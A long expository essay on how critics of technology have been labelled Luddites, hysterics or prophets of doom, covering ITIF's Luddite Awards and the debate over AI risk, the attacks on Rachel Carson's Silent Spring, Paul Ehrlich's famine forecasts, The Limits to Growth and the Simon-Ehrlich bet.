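An optimist would reply that people can move to tasks that machines do badly, and that cheap machines also make goods cheap. The disagreement is then about whether enough such tasks will remain and whether the people who need them can do them. The Angry Bear post *The Luddite Fallacy Fallacy* argues that the Luddites were wrong in their own day but are right today, at least in the United States, because human abilities are limited. It notes that half of all people have an IQ below 100. That is true by definition and was equally true in 1812, so the argument also needs evidence that new jobs have become harder to learn.

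The name is unfair to the original Luddites, who mostly did not make this argument. They complained about their own trades, and one trade can be ruined, as handloom weaving was, even while the economy as a whole gains jobs.

Naming an argument after an insult also makes it embarrassing to hold, whether or not it is correct. An economist writing for Econlib had to explain that he had not meant to accuse the writer Reihan Salam of believing the Luddite fallacy. The Cato Institute's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* says that the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief "cannot fairly be called a Luddite" before reporting that he worried about technology's effect on the distribution of income. When the economist Lawrence Summers discussed technology's long-term effect on employment, Mokyr (2022) described the position as "neo-Luddite".

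Still, "Luddite fallacy" is more useful than "Luddite" alone, because it refers to a specific error. Someone accused of it can check whether she assumed a fixed amount of work. The accusation doesn't apply if she argued that wages would fall, or that new jobs would come too late for the people who lost the old ones.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used the word in its widest sense in its annual Luddite Awards, which began with 2014. According to Loeb, in *Warding Off General Ludd*, the varied targets included the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and the Vermont legislature, for requiring labels on genetically modified food. Loeb objected that ITIF assumed innovation is the source of progress, which was the point in dispute, and then attacked the people who doubted it.

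According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, first place in the Luddite Awards for 2014 went to the states that had stopped Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers. Musk was on the list a year later.

ITIF (2015) announced ten new nominees on December 21 and gave the public about a month to vote online for the worst. ITIF had picked the nominees itself and written the case against each. One nomination was for "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, among them Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Others were for campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that limited automatic license-plate readers, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labeling. In January, ITIF (2016) declared the AI alarmists the winners with 27 percent of the vote but did not say how many people had voted.

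ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, gave two reasons. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, if it ever came, so worrying about it was premature. He also warned that frightening the public and policymakers could dry up funding for AI research, other than research on how to control AI. These reasons concern the likelihood and timing of the harm and the effect of the warning on research funding, but not how a very capable system might escape human control.

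Atkinson also conceded when announcing the result that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but said they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse. In remarks to CNET that ITIF (2016) reposted, he called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" and accepted that it was reasonable to ask for AI to be safe. He objected to a tone that he said scared people, but that objection would apply just as well if the danger were real.

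ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). Musk hardly fit that definition, since he had paid for $10 million of research on keeping AI beneficial and had just helped found OpenAI, an AI laboratory with a billion dollars in funding. His company SpaceX also launched and landed a rocket on the day he was nominated. The definition fits Hawking a little better, because he supported a ban on one technology, autonomous weapons.

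The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark replied within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). Tegmark had a stake in the dispute because he was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letters on AI that ITIF was attacking. He and Russell pointed out that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also warned about machines more capable than people. If Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

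They also answered Atkinson's reasons. Surveys of AI researchers produced estimates ranging from never to fairly soon, so the date was open to debate. The hardest safety questions might take decades to solve, which was a reason to start early even if the danger was distant. Investment in AI had also reached a record while the debate about its dangers was heating up. The field still doesn't seem short of money, since by June 2026, according to NPR, New York was close to passing a pause on new data centers for AI.

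Maynard (2015), in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, wrote that caution is different from smashing machines. He cited a European catalog of cases, including asbestos, in which people had ignored early warnings and others had suffered as a result. He also saw that Musk would in effect speed AI up by founding OpenAI in response to his own fears.

In April 2016, *Nature* published the editorial *Anticipating artificial intelligence*, which BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* (2016) describes as a rebuke to ITIF. The editorial said the scenario of machines improving themselves beyond human control "cannot be discounted". It also objected to treating everyone concerned about AI as worried about that scenario, when narrower systems already posed risks such as mass surveillance.

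Some of the other nominees' views have since become ordinary. Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 46% of respondents opposed police license-plate cameras and 38% supported them. Opponents this numerous are hard to describe as a fringe that hates machines, whether or not they are right.

### Taking the name back

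Some critics of technology had already adopted the name. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". According to The Conversation, she compared her generation to the early Luddites, saying both were defending their livelihoods and communities. She proposed dismantling whole classes of technology, including nuclear power, genetic engineering and chemical technologies. In April 1996 a "Second Luddite Congress" met in a Quaker meeting hall in Barnesville, Ohio, and called for passive resistance to consumerism and to the technologies of the computer age. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale had a large part in its manifesto.

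These neo-Luddites took back the name but kept much of the meaning their opponents had given it. ITIF's definition fits Glendinning much better than it fits the framework knitters.

Later writers have tried to change the meaning too. In *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, Sadowski (2021) argued that a technology is worthwhile only to the extent that it benefits society, and that people should have more power over the systems that structure their lives. Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, retold the rebellion in his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*. He told NPR that the real Luddites oppose technology "being used to exploit people", a view that does not rule out using new technology.

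Young people in Luddite clubs often do not want smartphones. According to The Conversation, members of New York's Luddite Club favor flip phones, crafts, parks and printed books, and regard screens as bad for mental health. Similar clubs have spread to college campuses, and in June 2026 anonymous activists in New York held a series of events without social media that they called the "Summer of Ludd". These groups object to what a device does to its user, which has little to do with wages or who owns the machines.

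People still use "Luddite" as an insult. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said on a podcast in 2026 that the idea of AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea" that events were disproving every day. If he is right, he could show it with employment figures and without the label. The sociologist Steven Vallas told Northeastern Global News that the word had become a "cudgel" for portraying critics as irrational. His colleague Adam Cooper, a linguist, said it had shifted from a name that a group used for itself to one that outsiders used against it. Since the 1990s, some people have adopted the name with pride while others have used it as an insult, so a listener has to know who is speaking to tell which is meant.

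### The association with violence

A critic who adopts the name also takes on its history, which includes threats to burn down houses and the murder of William Horsfall. Opponents can also cite more recent attacks. Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured twenty-three with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. In 2011 a group in Mexico opposed to nanotechnology sent a bomb to a university, and in 2012 anarchists claimed responsibility for shooting an Italian nuclear executive.

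Sale insisted that neo-Luddites did not want to commit violence, and the manifesto of the Ohio congress rejected it. But they had chosen a name that most people who knew its origin associated with men smashing machines with hammers. Merchant has the same difficulty when he praises the Luddites for waging "a tactical rebellion".

The association can also hurt people who never chose the name. Donnelly noticed this in *Discover*'s attack on opponents of genetic engineering, who had gone to court, whereas Luddism was known as a violent movement. In the report that accompanied its nominations, ITIF (2015) wrote that neo-Luddites had given up sledgehammers for "something much more powerful: bad ideas", which makes arguing against a technology sound worse than smashing it. A resident who speaks against a data center at a planning meeting is using a lawful channel that the Luddites mostly lacked,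 and calling her a Luddite obscures that difference.

Violence against technology companies is a real concern, and people who warn about it are not necessarily trying to smear anyone. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that the industry's promoters are partly responsible, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Whether or not that is right, police looking for the next bomber need evidence of threats and weapons, and a person's opinion of AI is poor evidence of either.

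## Rachel Carson and the charge of hysteria, 1962 to 1963

In *Silent Spring*, the American biologist Rachel Carson (1962) warned that new synthetic pesticides were killing wildlife and might be slowly harming people. Unlike the Luddites, she could not be linked to violence. Her critics called her emotional, mystical and unqualified. Several also argued that she was wrong, and some of their arguments were good.

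### What Carson claimed

DDT and similar insecticides came into wide use at the end of the Second World War. Many of them are persistent, meaning they stay poisonous for years after spraying. Carson argued that people were spreading them over farms, forests and towns with little research into what they did to soil, water, wildlife and humans. The sprays killed birds and fish. They also killed the insects that preyed on pests, so some pests came back in greater numbers. Many pests were becoming resistant too, and she reported 137 resistant species by 1960, compared with about a dozen before 1945. She also believed that pesticides were causing cancer.

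Apart from those about cancer, Carson's claims were mostly about damage that had already happened, which made them easier to check than the famine forecasts that Paul Ehrlich and others made later in the decade.

One of her examples was Clear Lake in California, where swarms of gnats annoyed anglers and residents without biting them. In 1949 a control program treated the lake with DDD, a close relative of DDT, at one part to 70 million parts of water. The gnats returned, and in 1954 the program used one part to 50 million. That winter the lake's western grebes, which eat fish, began to die. More died after a third treatment in 1957, and someone finally analyzed their fat. Carson gave these concentrations:

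| Where | DDD, parts per million |
|---|---|
| Lake water | 0.02 at most |
| Plankton | About 5 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40 to 300 |
| A brown bullhead, a predatory fish | 2,500 |
| Fat of dead grebes | 1,600 |

Plankton absorb DDD from the water. A fish burns or excretes most of what it eats but stores much of the DDD in its fat. If it ate a hundred times its weight in plankton and kept a tenth of the DDD, its body would hold ten times the plankton's concentration, or 50 parts per million. DDD builds up in the same way in whatever eats the fish. The lake had more than 1,000 nesting pairs of grebes before the first treatment and about 30 in 1960. Carson wrote that plankton held about 25 times as much DDD as the water ever did, but her own figures make it 250 times, so she understated the increase from water to plankton.

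Carson objected to the indiscriminate use of pesticides by people who did not know the dangers, on people who had not agreed to it. She did not ask for a ban on all pesticides. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used", she wrote. She praised apple growers in Nova Scotia who still sprayed, but lightly and at times chosen to spare useful insects. She wanted more work on alternatives, such as bringing in a pest's natural enemies or releasing sterile males.

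Carson's language was much less moderate than her proposals. She wrote of a "chemical death rain" and compared the public to guests of the Borgias. The biologist Roy Edwards (1962), who reviewed the book in a Canadian journal under the title *Silent Spring*, described it as a case for the prosecution, but unlike many other readers, he noticed that she accepted pesticides in some cases.

### Answers to a ban she had not proposed

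The *New Yorker* published excerpts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962, three months before the book came out. In July, Chemical Week's *Nature Is for the Birds* (1962) grouped opponents of pesticides with opponents of blood transfusions, and said they ranged from "superstition-ridden illiterates to educated scientists". The editorial also argued that they all wrongly assumed that whatever is natural is good. Some may have, but Carson's evidence that pesticides did harm, such as the deaths of grebes at Clear Lake, did not depend on that assumption.

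Velsicol, the only maker of the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, tried to stop the publication of *Silent Spring*. Its lawyer, Louis McLean, wrote to the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, suggesting that Carson might belong to a conspiracy to cut the use of farm chemicals in the West. He said this would reduce the country's food supply to "East-curtain parity", the level of the communist countries. According to *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007), Velsicol also advised the National Audubon Society against printing excerpts, on the grounds that everyone had "wives and children to feed".

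But McLean's five-page letter also listed alleged errors in detail, according to *Velsicol Chemical vs. Rachel Carson* (Gittleman, 2010). The editor in chief, Paul Brooks, replied that his firm had checked Carson's sources against those points and still found her account accurate and fair. Velsicol never sued. The list of errors deserved an answer, but the hint about communism was an attempt to poison the well, since readers would distrust a communist agent's footnotes even if they were accurate.

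In October 1962 the chemical company Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of the opening chapter of Carson's *Silent Spring*. Carson had imagined a town where pesticides had silenced the birds and killed children, and she admitted that no single town had suffered all of this. Monsanto imagined famine and disease in a world without pesticides. The parody made a valid point about the value of pesticides, and it was fair to answer one frightening story with another. But it described the results of a total ban, which Carson had not proposed.

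Other critics did the same. In *Time* magazine, the entomologist George Decker said that if North America let nature take its course, it would have 200 million "surplus human beings" to dispose of. Robert White-Stevens, an executive at the chemical company American Cyanamid, said on CBS television on April 3, 1963, that following Carson's teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. In a speech after the book came out, Carson quoted a Pennsylvania newspaper's report on two county farm offices. Nobody the reporter spoke to there had read the book, but "all disapproved of it heartily".

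In a statement replayed in the American Experience television documentary *Rachel Carson*, White-Stevens also said that Carson thought the balance of nature was a major force in human survival, whereas modern scientists believed that "man is steadily controlling nature". This roughly described their disagreement. In his speeches, according to Krupke and colleagues, he went further and called her "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature".

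Neither version dealt with her evidence. In California, for example, an imported beetle had kept a scale insect off the citrus trees since the late nineteenth century. When growers turned to DDT and similar sprays in the 1940s, the beetles died in many places and the scale insect did more damage than it had in fifty years. According to The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *CBS Reports*, Carson replied on the CBS program that her critics seemed to think the arrival of human beings had "repealed" the balance of nature.

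White-Stevens made one testable argument, that the Audubon Society's Christmas counts showed nearly 1,200% more robins than two decades earlier. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, scientists quickly refuted this after it appeared in a journal in 1964. A raw total can rise just because more people go out to count.

The companies' trade association paid for much of the campaign. Krupke and colleagues put its spending at more than $250,000, though the Environment & Society Portal gives a tenth of that. The association also warned editors that favorable reviews could cost them advertising.

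### Whether the doses were harmful

*Time* made the charge of hysteria in its *Biology* review of late September 1962. The review accused Carson of using "emotion-fanning words" when she wrote that pesticides occur in mothers' milk and probably in the tissues of unborn children. The reviewer did not say in that passage whether this was true. In *Use of Pesticides* (May 1963), a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee asked for studies of both questions.

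*Time*'s reviewer then called her case "unfair, one-sided, and hysterically overemphatic", and this time gave reasons. Wayland Hayes of the US Public Health Service and his colleagues had fed 51 convict volunteers 200 times the normal amount of DDT. It built up in their bodies for about a year, and then they excreted it as fast as they took it in. Doctors found them as healthy as a comparison group.

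This experiment was good evidence that DDT does not quickly poison adults, but it could show very little about cancer. The President's panel reported 18 months of observation in what appears to be the same experiment, and Carson had pointed out that cancers caused by workplace chemicals can take 15 to 30 years to appear.

*Time* also objected to two of her sentences. She had written that an insecticide poisons all life it touches, and the reviewer correctly replied that any housewife who had survived using a can of bug spray could see the mistake. He also dismissed as nonsense her claim that adding pesticides to water anywhere threatens the purity of water everywhere. That claim is also exaggerated if taken literally, but Carson was explaining that groundwater moves and feeds streams. She went on to describe chemical waste near Denver that had traveled about three miles underground to farmers'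 wells.

The biochemist William Darby (1962) reviewed *Silent Spring* in *Chemical and Engineering News* on October 1, under the title *Silence, Miss Carson*. He used more labels than *Time* and made better arguments. He predicted that the book would appeal to organic gardeners, opponents of fluoride, "pseudo-scientists and faddists", and that it would aggravate its readers' "neurotic anxiety". He also pointed out that almost anything, including water and salt, is poisonous in a large enough quantity. Regulators usually set the legal limit for residues on food at a hundredth of the smallest dose that had any effect on the most sensitive animals tested. Darby wrote that Carson had not produced a single example of a person injured by those residues.

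His last point was serious, because much of her case concerned ordinary people eating ordinary food. But his account of the legal limits was too generous. The President's Science Advisory Committee found that regulators had set limits for dieldrin, aldrin and some other insecticides although nobody had found a dose that left animals unaffected, so nobody knew how wide the margin of safety was for those chemicals.

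### Her sex and her credentials

Carson had a master's degree in zoology and had been editor in chief of publications at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, but she had no doctorate or university post. Darby compared her qualifications with those of "our distinguished scientific leaders" and concluded that people should ignore the book. Another nutrition expert, Stare, wrote in 1963 that nothing in the book justified calling her a scientist.

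Carson listed her sources over 55 pages, so scientists could judge the book without relying on her credentials, though credentials do matter to readers who cannot judge the toxicology. In 1964 a reviewer named Davis checked 23 of her more striking examples and figures. He found the facts "essentially correct" but heavily selected, and her interpretation "sometimes rather elastic". He also complained that she left out the great successes of chemical pest control.

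In 1964 Robert Rudd reached the same conclusions as Carson in a book for scientists. One of Carson's defenders, quoted by Krupke and colleagues, wrote that her opponents could not attack Rudd's professional status, style or choice of audience, so they mostly ignored him. That suggests they attacked Carson's credentials because they were a convenient target, although a book for specialists also threatened pesticide sales less.

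Remarks about Carson's sex let people explain her warning without examining it. Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* quotes a letter to the *New Yorker* saying it was "just like a woman to be scared to death of a few little bugs". Ezra Taft Benson, a former secretary of agriculture, wrote privately to former President Eisenhower that Carson was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster" was so worried about genetics. She was worried because some pesticides had damaged chromosomes in experiments on plants.

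"Hysterical" carried some of the same meaning, since the word comes from the Greek for womb and doctors long treated hysteria as a women's illness. *Time* applied it to Carson's argument, not directly to her. In an introduction to the 2002 edition of *Silent Spring*, her biographer Linda Lear sums up the industry's view of Carson as "a hysterical woman."

Carson also questioned her opponents' independence. She wrote that chemical companies paid for the research of some leading entomologists, and asked how far anyone could believe these scientists when they said insecticides were harmless. The question was reasonable, but Krupke and colleagues note that she never published evidence that the money had changed anyone's results.

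### What the President's scientists found

Darby had named the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee among the responsible experts whose "sound appraisals" Carson ignored. On May 15, 1963, Kennedy released the report by the committee's nine-member panel on pesticides. It dealt with most of her main claims:

| Carson's claim | The panel's finding |
|---|---|
| Persistent pesticides spread far from where people use them | Agreed. It reported DDT in fish far out at sea, and an average of 12 parts per million in Americans' body fat. |
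| They build up along food chains | Agreed, with Clear Lake as an example. It thought people were at less risk, because the chains that produce their food are short and easier to control. |
| Spraying kills birds and fish | Agreed. Bird deaths approached 80% in some heavily treated areas, and some programs killed wildlife even when they went exactly as planned. |
| Officials approve pesticides with too little research | Largely agreed. It found the evidence behind some residue limits inadequate. |
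| Residues in food endanger people | Mostly disagreed. Residues were low and rarely above federal limits, though in certain states 3% of fresh produce was well above them. |
| DDT harms people | Unproven. Its toxicity to people was low, and its long-term effects were unknown. |
| Pesticides cause cancer | Unsettled. Rats fed DDT at 5 parts per million developed no tumors, but dieldrin and aldrin at 10 parts per million quadrupled liver tumors in mice. |

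The panel valued pesticides highly and said their use must continue, but it recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. As a first step, it recommended restricting their widespread use except against insects that carry disease. It also wrote that until *Silent Spring* appeared, people were generally unaware that pesticides were toxic.

The evidence on wildlife soon grew stronger. President Johnson's Task Force on Environmental Pollution (1964) found pesticide residues in Antarctic penguins and concluded that pesticides had probably caused or contributed to drastic declines in eagles and ospreys.

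### Cancer

Carson's critics were most justified in saying that she overstated the danger to people, which she did most in her chapter on cancer. She called it alarming that cancers caused 15% of American deaths in 1958, compared with 4% in 1900. But cancer's share of deaths rises when other causes kill fewer people, and far fewer Americans were dying young of infections by 1958.

Carson also relied on a doctor at the Mayo Clinic who said that nearly all his patients with leukemia and similar diseases had been exposed to pesticides and other chemicals. But she also wrote that nearly everyone now carried these chemicals, so without a comparison group of healthy people, his observation is weak evidence that the chemicals caused the diseases. One of her cases was a woman who sprayed her basement for spiders in August and September and died of acute leukemia soon afterward, although Carson wrote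 that leukemia began to appear among Hiroshima survivors three years after the bomb. She thought the delay might sometimes be shorter.

She was right that the question was open and that few people were studying it. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, based on strong evidence from animals and limited evidence from people. That classification supports her suspicion about DDT but is far from establishing the toll her chapter implied.

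### DDT and malaria

In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency ended nearly all remaining use of DDT on American crops. The order still allowed officials to use DDT against disease and American companies to export it. Lear regretted the export exception, because exported DDT went on polluting the oceans.

Critics had raised malaria long before the ban. Darby cited a campaign in Mexico, based largely on spraying the inside of houses, that since 1957 had reduced the number of people living in malarious areas from 18 million to 1.5 million. This was a strong example of a benefit Carson passed over. But he also wrote that she thought it neither wise nor responsible to use pesticides against insect-borne disease. She had asked whether it was wise or responsible to fight the problem with methods that were "rapidly making it worse", by which she meant breeding resistant insects. The World Health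 Organization (WHO) was also worried about resistance.

In 1971 Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked with White-Stevens at American Cyanamid, argued that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT, bring down the campaign against malaria and cause deaths. Later writers said this had happened and blamed Carson for millions of deaths. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler.

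The exceptions in the American order do not fully refute Jukes, because he was predicting how other countries would react. The history is more direct evidence against him. According to the Environment & Society Portal, which takes Carson's side, mosquitoes were already becoming resistant by the early 1970s because farmers had used so much DDT, and the WHO gave up DDT reluctantly, for reasons that had nothing to do with *Silent Spring*. If so, using less DDT on crops would have helped keep it effective against malaria. To blame Carson for deaths, a critic would have to show that governments or donors abandoned DDT in places where it still worked, and that they did so because of her book or the ban.

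## The Limits to Growth, Paul Ehrlich and the "prophets of doom"

"Prophet of doom" is a criticism of a person's record of predictions, and the American biologist Paul Ehrlich had made a prediction that failed. In 1968 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. Critics used similar names for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team behind The Limits to Growth (1972), whose computer model suggested that growth would end in collapse before 2100 unless people changed course. The two warnings were different kinds of claim, so Ehrlich's failed prediction is weaker evidence against the MIT team's warning than the shared label implies.

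### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist, known to other scientists for his work on butterflies and flowering plants, when he published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. According to Smithsonian Magazine, readers ignored it at first. By 1971 it had sold more than 2 million copies, as The Conversation's *A long fuse* recounts, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on *The Tonight Show*.

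The book began by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Retro Report lists later forecasts by Ehrlich, including 65 million American deaths from famine and even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*, he thought India would be among the first countries to starve because its farms could not keep up with its population.

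He was more careful in at least one passage, which the advocacy group American Vision quotes to attack him. He wrote that the existing level of misery might last another two decades if the optimists were right, but that massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were right. He thought the evidence favored the pessimists and that people should plan accordingly.

None of these disasters happened. The world's death rate fell, and Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) notes that the food supply per person has grown since the 1980s. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at about 1.1 million, a terrible number but a tiny fraction of what Ehrlich expected for the 1970s.

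Ehrlich was wrong in large part because he underestimated farmers. When he wrote, the Green Revolution was already raising harvests in poor countries through new high-yield seeds, used with fertilizer and pesticides. In India's East Punjab, real wages rose by 16% between 1963 and 1968 as these methods spread.

People who wrongly predict a disaster can sometimes say that their warning helped prevent it, but Ehrlich had ruled out that defense by writing that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". When he died in March 2026, the *New York Times* obituary called his forecasts "premature", and the Genetic Literacy Project objected strongly. The objection is fair, because Ehrlich forecast famines for the 1970s and that forecast had failed by 1980, whatever happens later.

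### How the 1972 model worked

The Club of Rome, an international association of about seventy scientists, economists and industrialists, wanted a study of the world's long-term problems. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for it, and Dennis Meadows directed the team at MIT. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers.

Their model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Population and capital each grow through a feedback loop. More people have more children, who have children in turn, and some of the goods factories produce are machines for more factories. As long as births exceed deaths and new machines outnumber those that wear out, growth is exponential, adding a percentage of an ever larger total. In 1970 the world's population was growing by about 2.1%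 a year, fast enough to double in 33 years.

Other loops hold growth back. If the population grows but the food supply doesn't, each person gets less to eat and more people die. As miners use up the best ores, they need more machinery to extract the same amount of metal, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

These restraints act late. A newborn can't have children for about fifteen years, and some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill. Growth continues in the meantime, so population and industry can rise well past what the land and resources can support. The MIT team called this "overshoot".

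In its "standard run", The Limits to Growth assumed that the world would go on working much as it had for the previous hundred years. The model roughly reproduced history from 1900 to 1970, when about 95% of the resources of 1900 were still left. After that, resources fall quickly. Industry has to put more and more of its capital into mining, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. It then collapses, and so do farms and hospitals, since they depend on fertilizer, equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die for lack of food and medical care.

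All this happens before 2100. The team left the vertical scales off the graphs and kept the dates vague because they thought the exact timing was meaningless. The underlying output did have dates, and according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, pollution in the standard run peaks in 2035 at eleven times its 1970s level.

The team then changed the assumptions to see whether technology could prevent the collapse:

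| Change to the model | What stopped growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
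| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

Growth ended before 2100 in every case. The MIT team concluded that people would have to deliberately limit population and industry, and that if they did, everyone's basic needs could be met far into the future.

### Scenarios and predictions

*The Limits to Growth* states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". It compares using the model to knowing that a ball thrown upward will slow down and fall, but not how high it will go. The model also assumed that people would keep their habits and values even during a collapse. The team did not believe this, so they trusted each run only up to the point where growth stopped.

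Despite its disclaimer, *The Limits to Growth* made conditional predictions that a critic could fairly hold the team to. It called a sudden and uncontrollable decline the "most probable result" if growth trends continued unchanged. It also said that without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century".

The Limits to Growth warned of what would happen if growth trends continued unchanged, but population growth has since slowed. If the population had kept growing at 2.1% a year from 3.5 billion in 1970, it would have reached about 10 billion by 2020, but it was nearer 8 billion. That doesn't refute the model, in which birth rates also fall as countries become richer.

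A table of reserves was easier to misread. It showed how many years known reserves of each material would last if use stayed constant and if it kept growing. Reserves that would last *s* years at a constant rate last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years if use grows at a rate *r*. Copper would last 36 years at constant use, but only 21 if use grew by 4.6% a year. Oil would last 20 years with growing use, so a reader could add 20 to 1970 and conclude that the book predicted oil would run out in 1990.

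The Limits to Growth did not predict that oil would run out by a fixed date. One estimate in its table had oil lasting 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times larger than those then known, and the book warned that real supplies would also depend on prices, new mining methods and substitutes. Ehrlich attached no such conditions to his prediction of mass famine in the 1970s.

### Doomsday as a syndrome

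Officials were using the label before the MIT study appeared. In 1970 Britain's Chief Alkali Inspectors, who regulated industrial air pollution, attacked "those prophets of doom" who predicted bizarre catastrophes and portrayed scientists as villains. Barr (1970) quoted them in *World's end*, a review of a book by the science writer Gordon Rattray Taylor, and conceded that Taylor wrote in a spirit of panic. The inspectors had a stake in this, because anyone who said pollution was out of control was also criticizing their work.

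According to Law & Liberty's *Paul Ehrlich's False Gospel*, *Nature* editor John Maddox objected in *The Doomsday Syndrome* (1972) that Ehrlich and the biologist Barry Commoner projected current trends indefinitely into the future and concluded that disaster must follow. This was a good reply to Ehrlich but a weaker one to the MIT team, who had built their model because they thought that extending each trend separately was misleading.

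Dixon, who reviewed the book in the *Spectator*, reported that Maddox also expected some of the difficulties to resolve themselves, because humans are intelligent and adaptable and had solved many problems before. This prediction is also an extrapolation, in this case from past success.

The word "syndrome" implies that pessimism is an illness, and Maddox later wrote about it as a genre. In *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, Maddox (1972) called a book by the physicist Dennis Gabor more erudite than most of "the doomsday literature". Gabor had described himself as an optimist and played down the danger of running out of raw materials, but Maddox thought his book would have the opposite effect. Three years later the *Spectator* printed Maddox's review of another book by Taylor under the title *Doom merchants* (Maddox, 1975), which also suggests that the pessimists were motivated by sales.

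### Models of Doom

Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973), a group at the University of Sussex, examined the MIT work at book length. In Britain their book had the neutral title *Thinking About the Future*. In the United States, Universe Books, which had also published the MIT study, sold it under the title it is now known by, *Models of doom*. The editors included a reply from the MIT team, so readers could compare the arguments.

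A model can only produce the consequences of what its builders put into it. Julien and Freeman (1974) expressed this objection in the title *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, which plays on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and on Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

The most important input is technology. In the MIT runs, population and industry keep compounding, but the main technological improvements happen only once, in 1975. Cutting the need for new resources to a quarter, for example, allows industry to double only twice more. If the improvements compounded too, the result could be very different. Chromium use was growing by 2.6% a year, which would exhaust known reserves in 95 years. If industry needed about 2.5% less chromium per unit of output every year, total use would stay level and the reserves would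 last 420 years.

The MIT team had considered part of this. In a separate model of chromium, they assumed that mining and processing methods would improve exponentially, but rising costs still ended its use after 125 years. They also argued that solving one shortage lets growth continue only until another shortage limits it. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to show how fast technology can improve in every sector at once, and for how long.

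Donella Meadows, the lead author, later listed her own doubts about the model. In a passage that EncycloReader quotes, she said she had great confidence in its general conclusion that the world economy was unstable, but somewhat less in the structure of its feedback loops. Other critics were harsher than the Sussex group. Resilience, a website that defends the book, quotes the verdict "irresponsible nonsense", a phrase that doesn't identify which assumption was wrong.

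### The bet over five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought shortages tend to correct themselves. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. He offered to bet that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run, and in 1980 Ehrlich accepted.

According to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Ehrlich chose the five metals and the period, ten years from September 29, 1980. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, or $1,000 in all. If a metal's price rose after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the increase in the value of that $200 worth, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon the decrease. A 24% fall in copper, for instance, would cost Ehrlich $48.

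All five became cheaper. The table compares the price changes with the MIT team's figures for how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. Our World in Data calculated the price changes from annual averages.

| Metal | Years that known reserves would last, from 1970 | Change in price, 1980 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 95 | Slightly lower |
| Copper | 21 | About 20% lower |
| Nickel | 53 | Slightly lower |
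| Tin | 15 | More than 60% lower |
| Tungsten | 28 | More than 60% lower |

Tin had the shortest time left. By that calculation, its known reserves would have run out in about 1985, but its price collapsed instead. Known reserves are only what companies have already found and can mine at a profit, so they are a poor guide to when a metal will run out.

In October 1990 Simon opened an envelope and found a check for $576.07. According to Weeks in *The Bet*, the envelope also held a sheet of metal prices but no note. The payment means that the basket had lost almost 58% of its value. The annual averages in the table suggest a noticeably smaller drop, but the men had agreed to use September prices.

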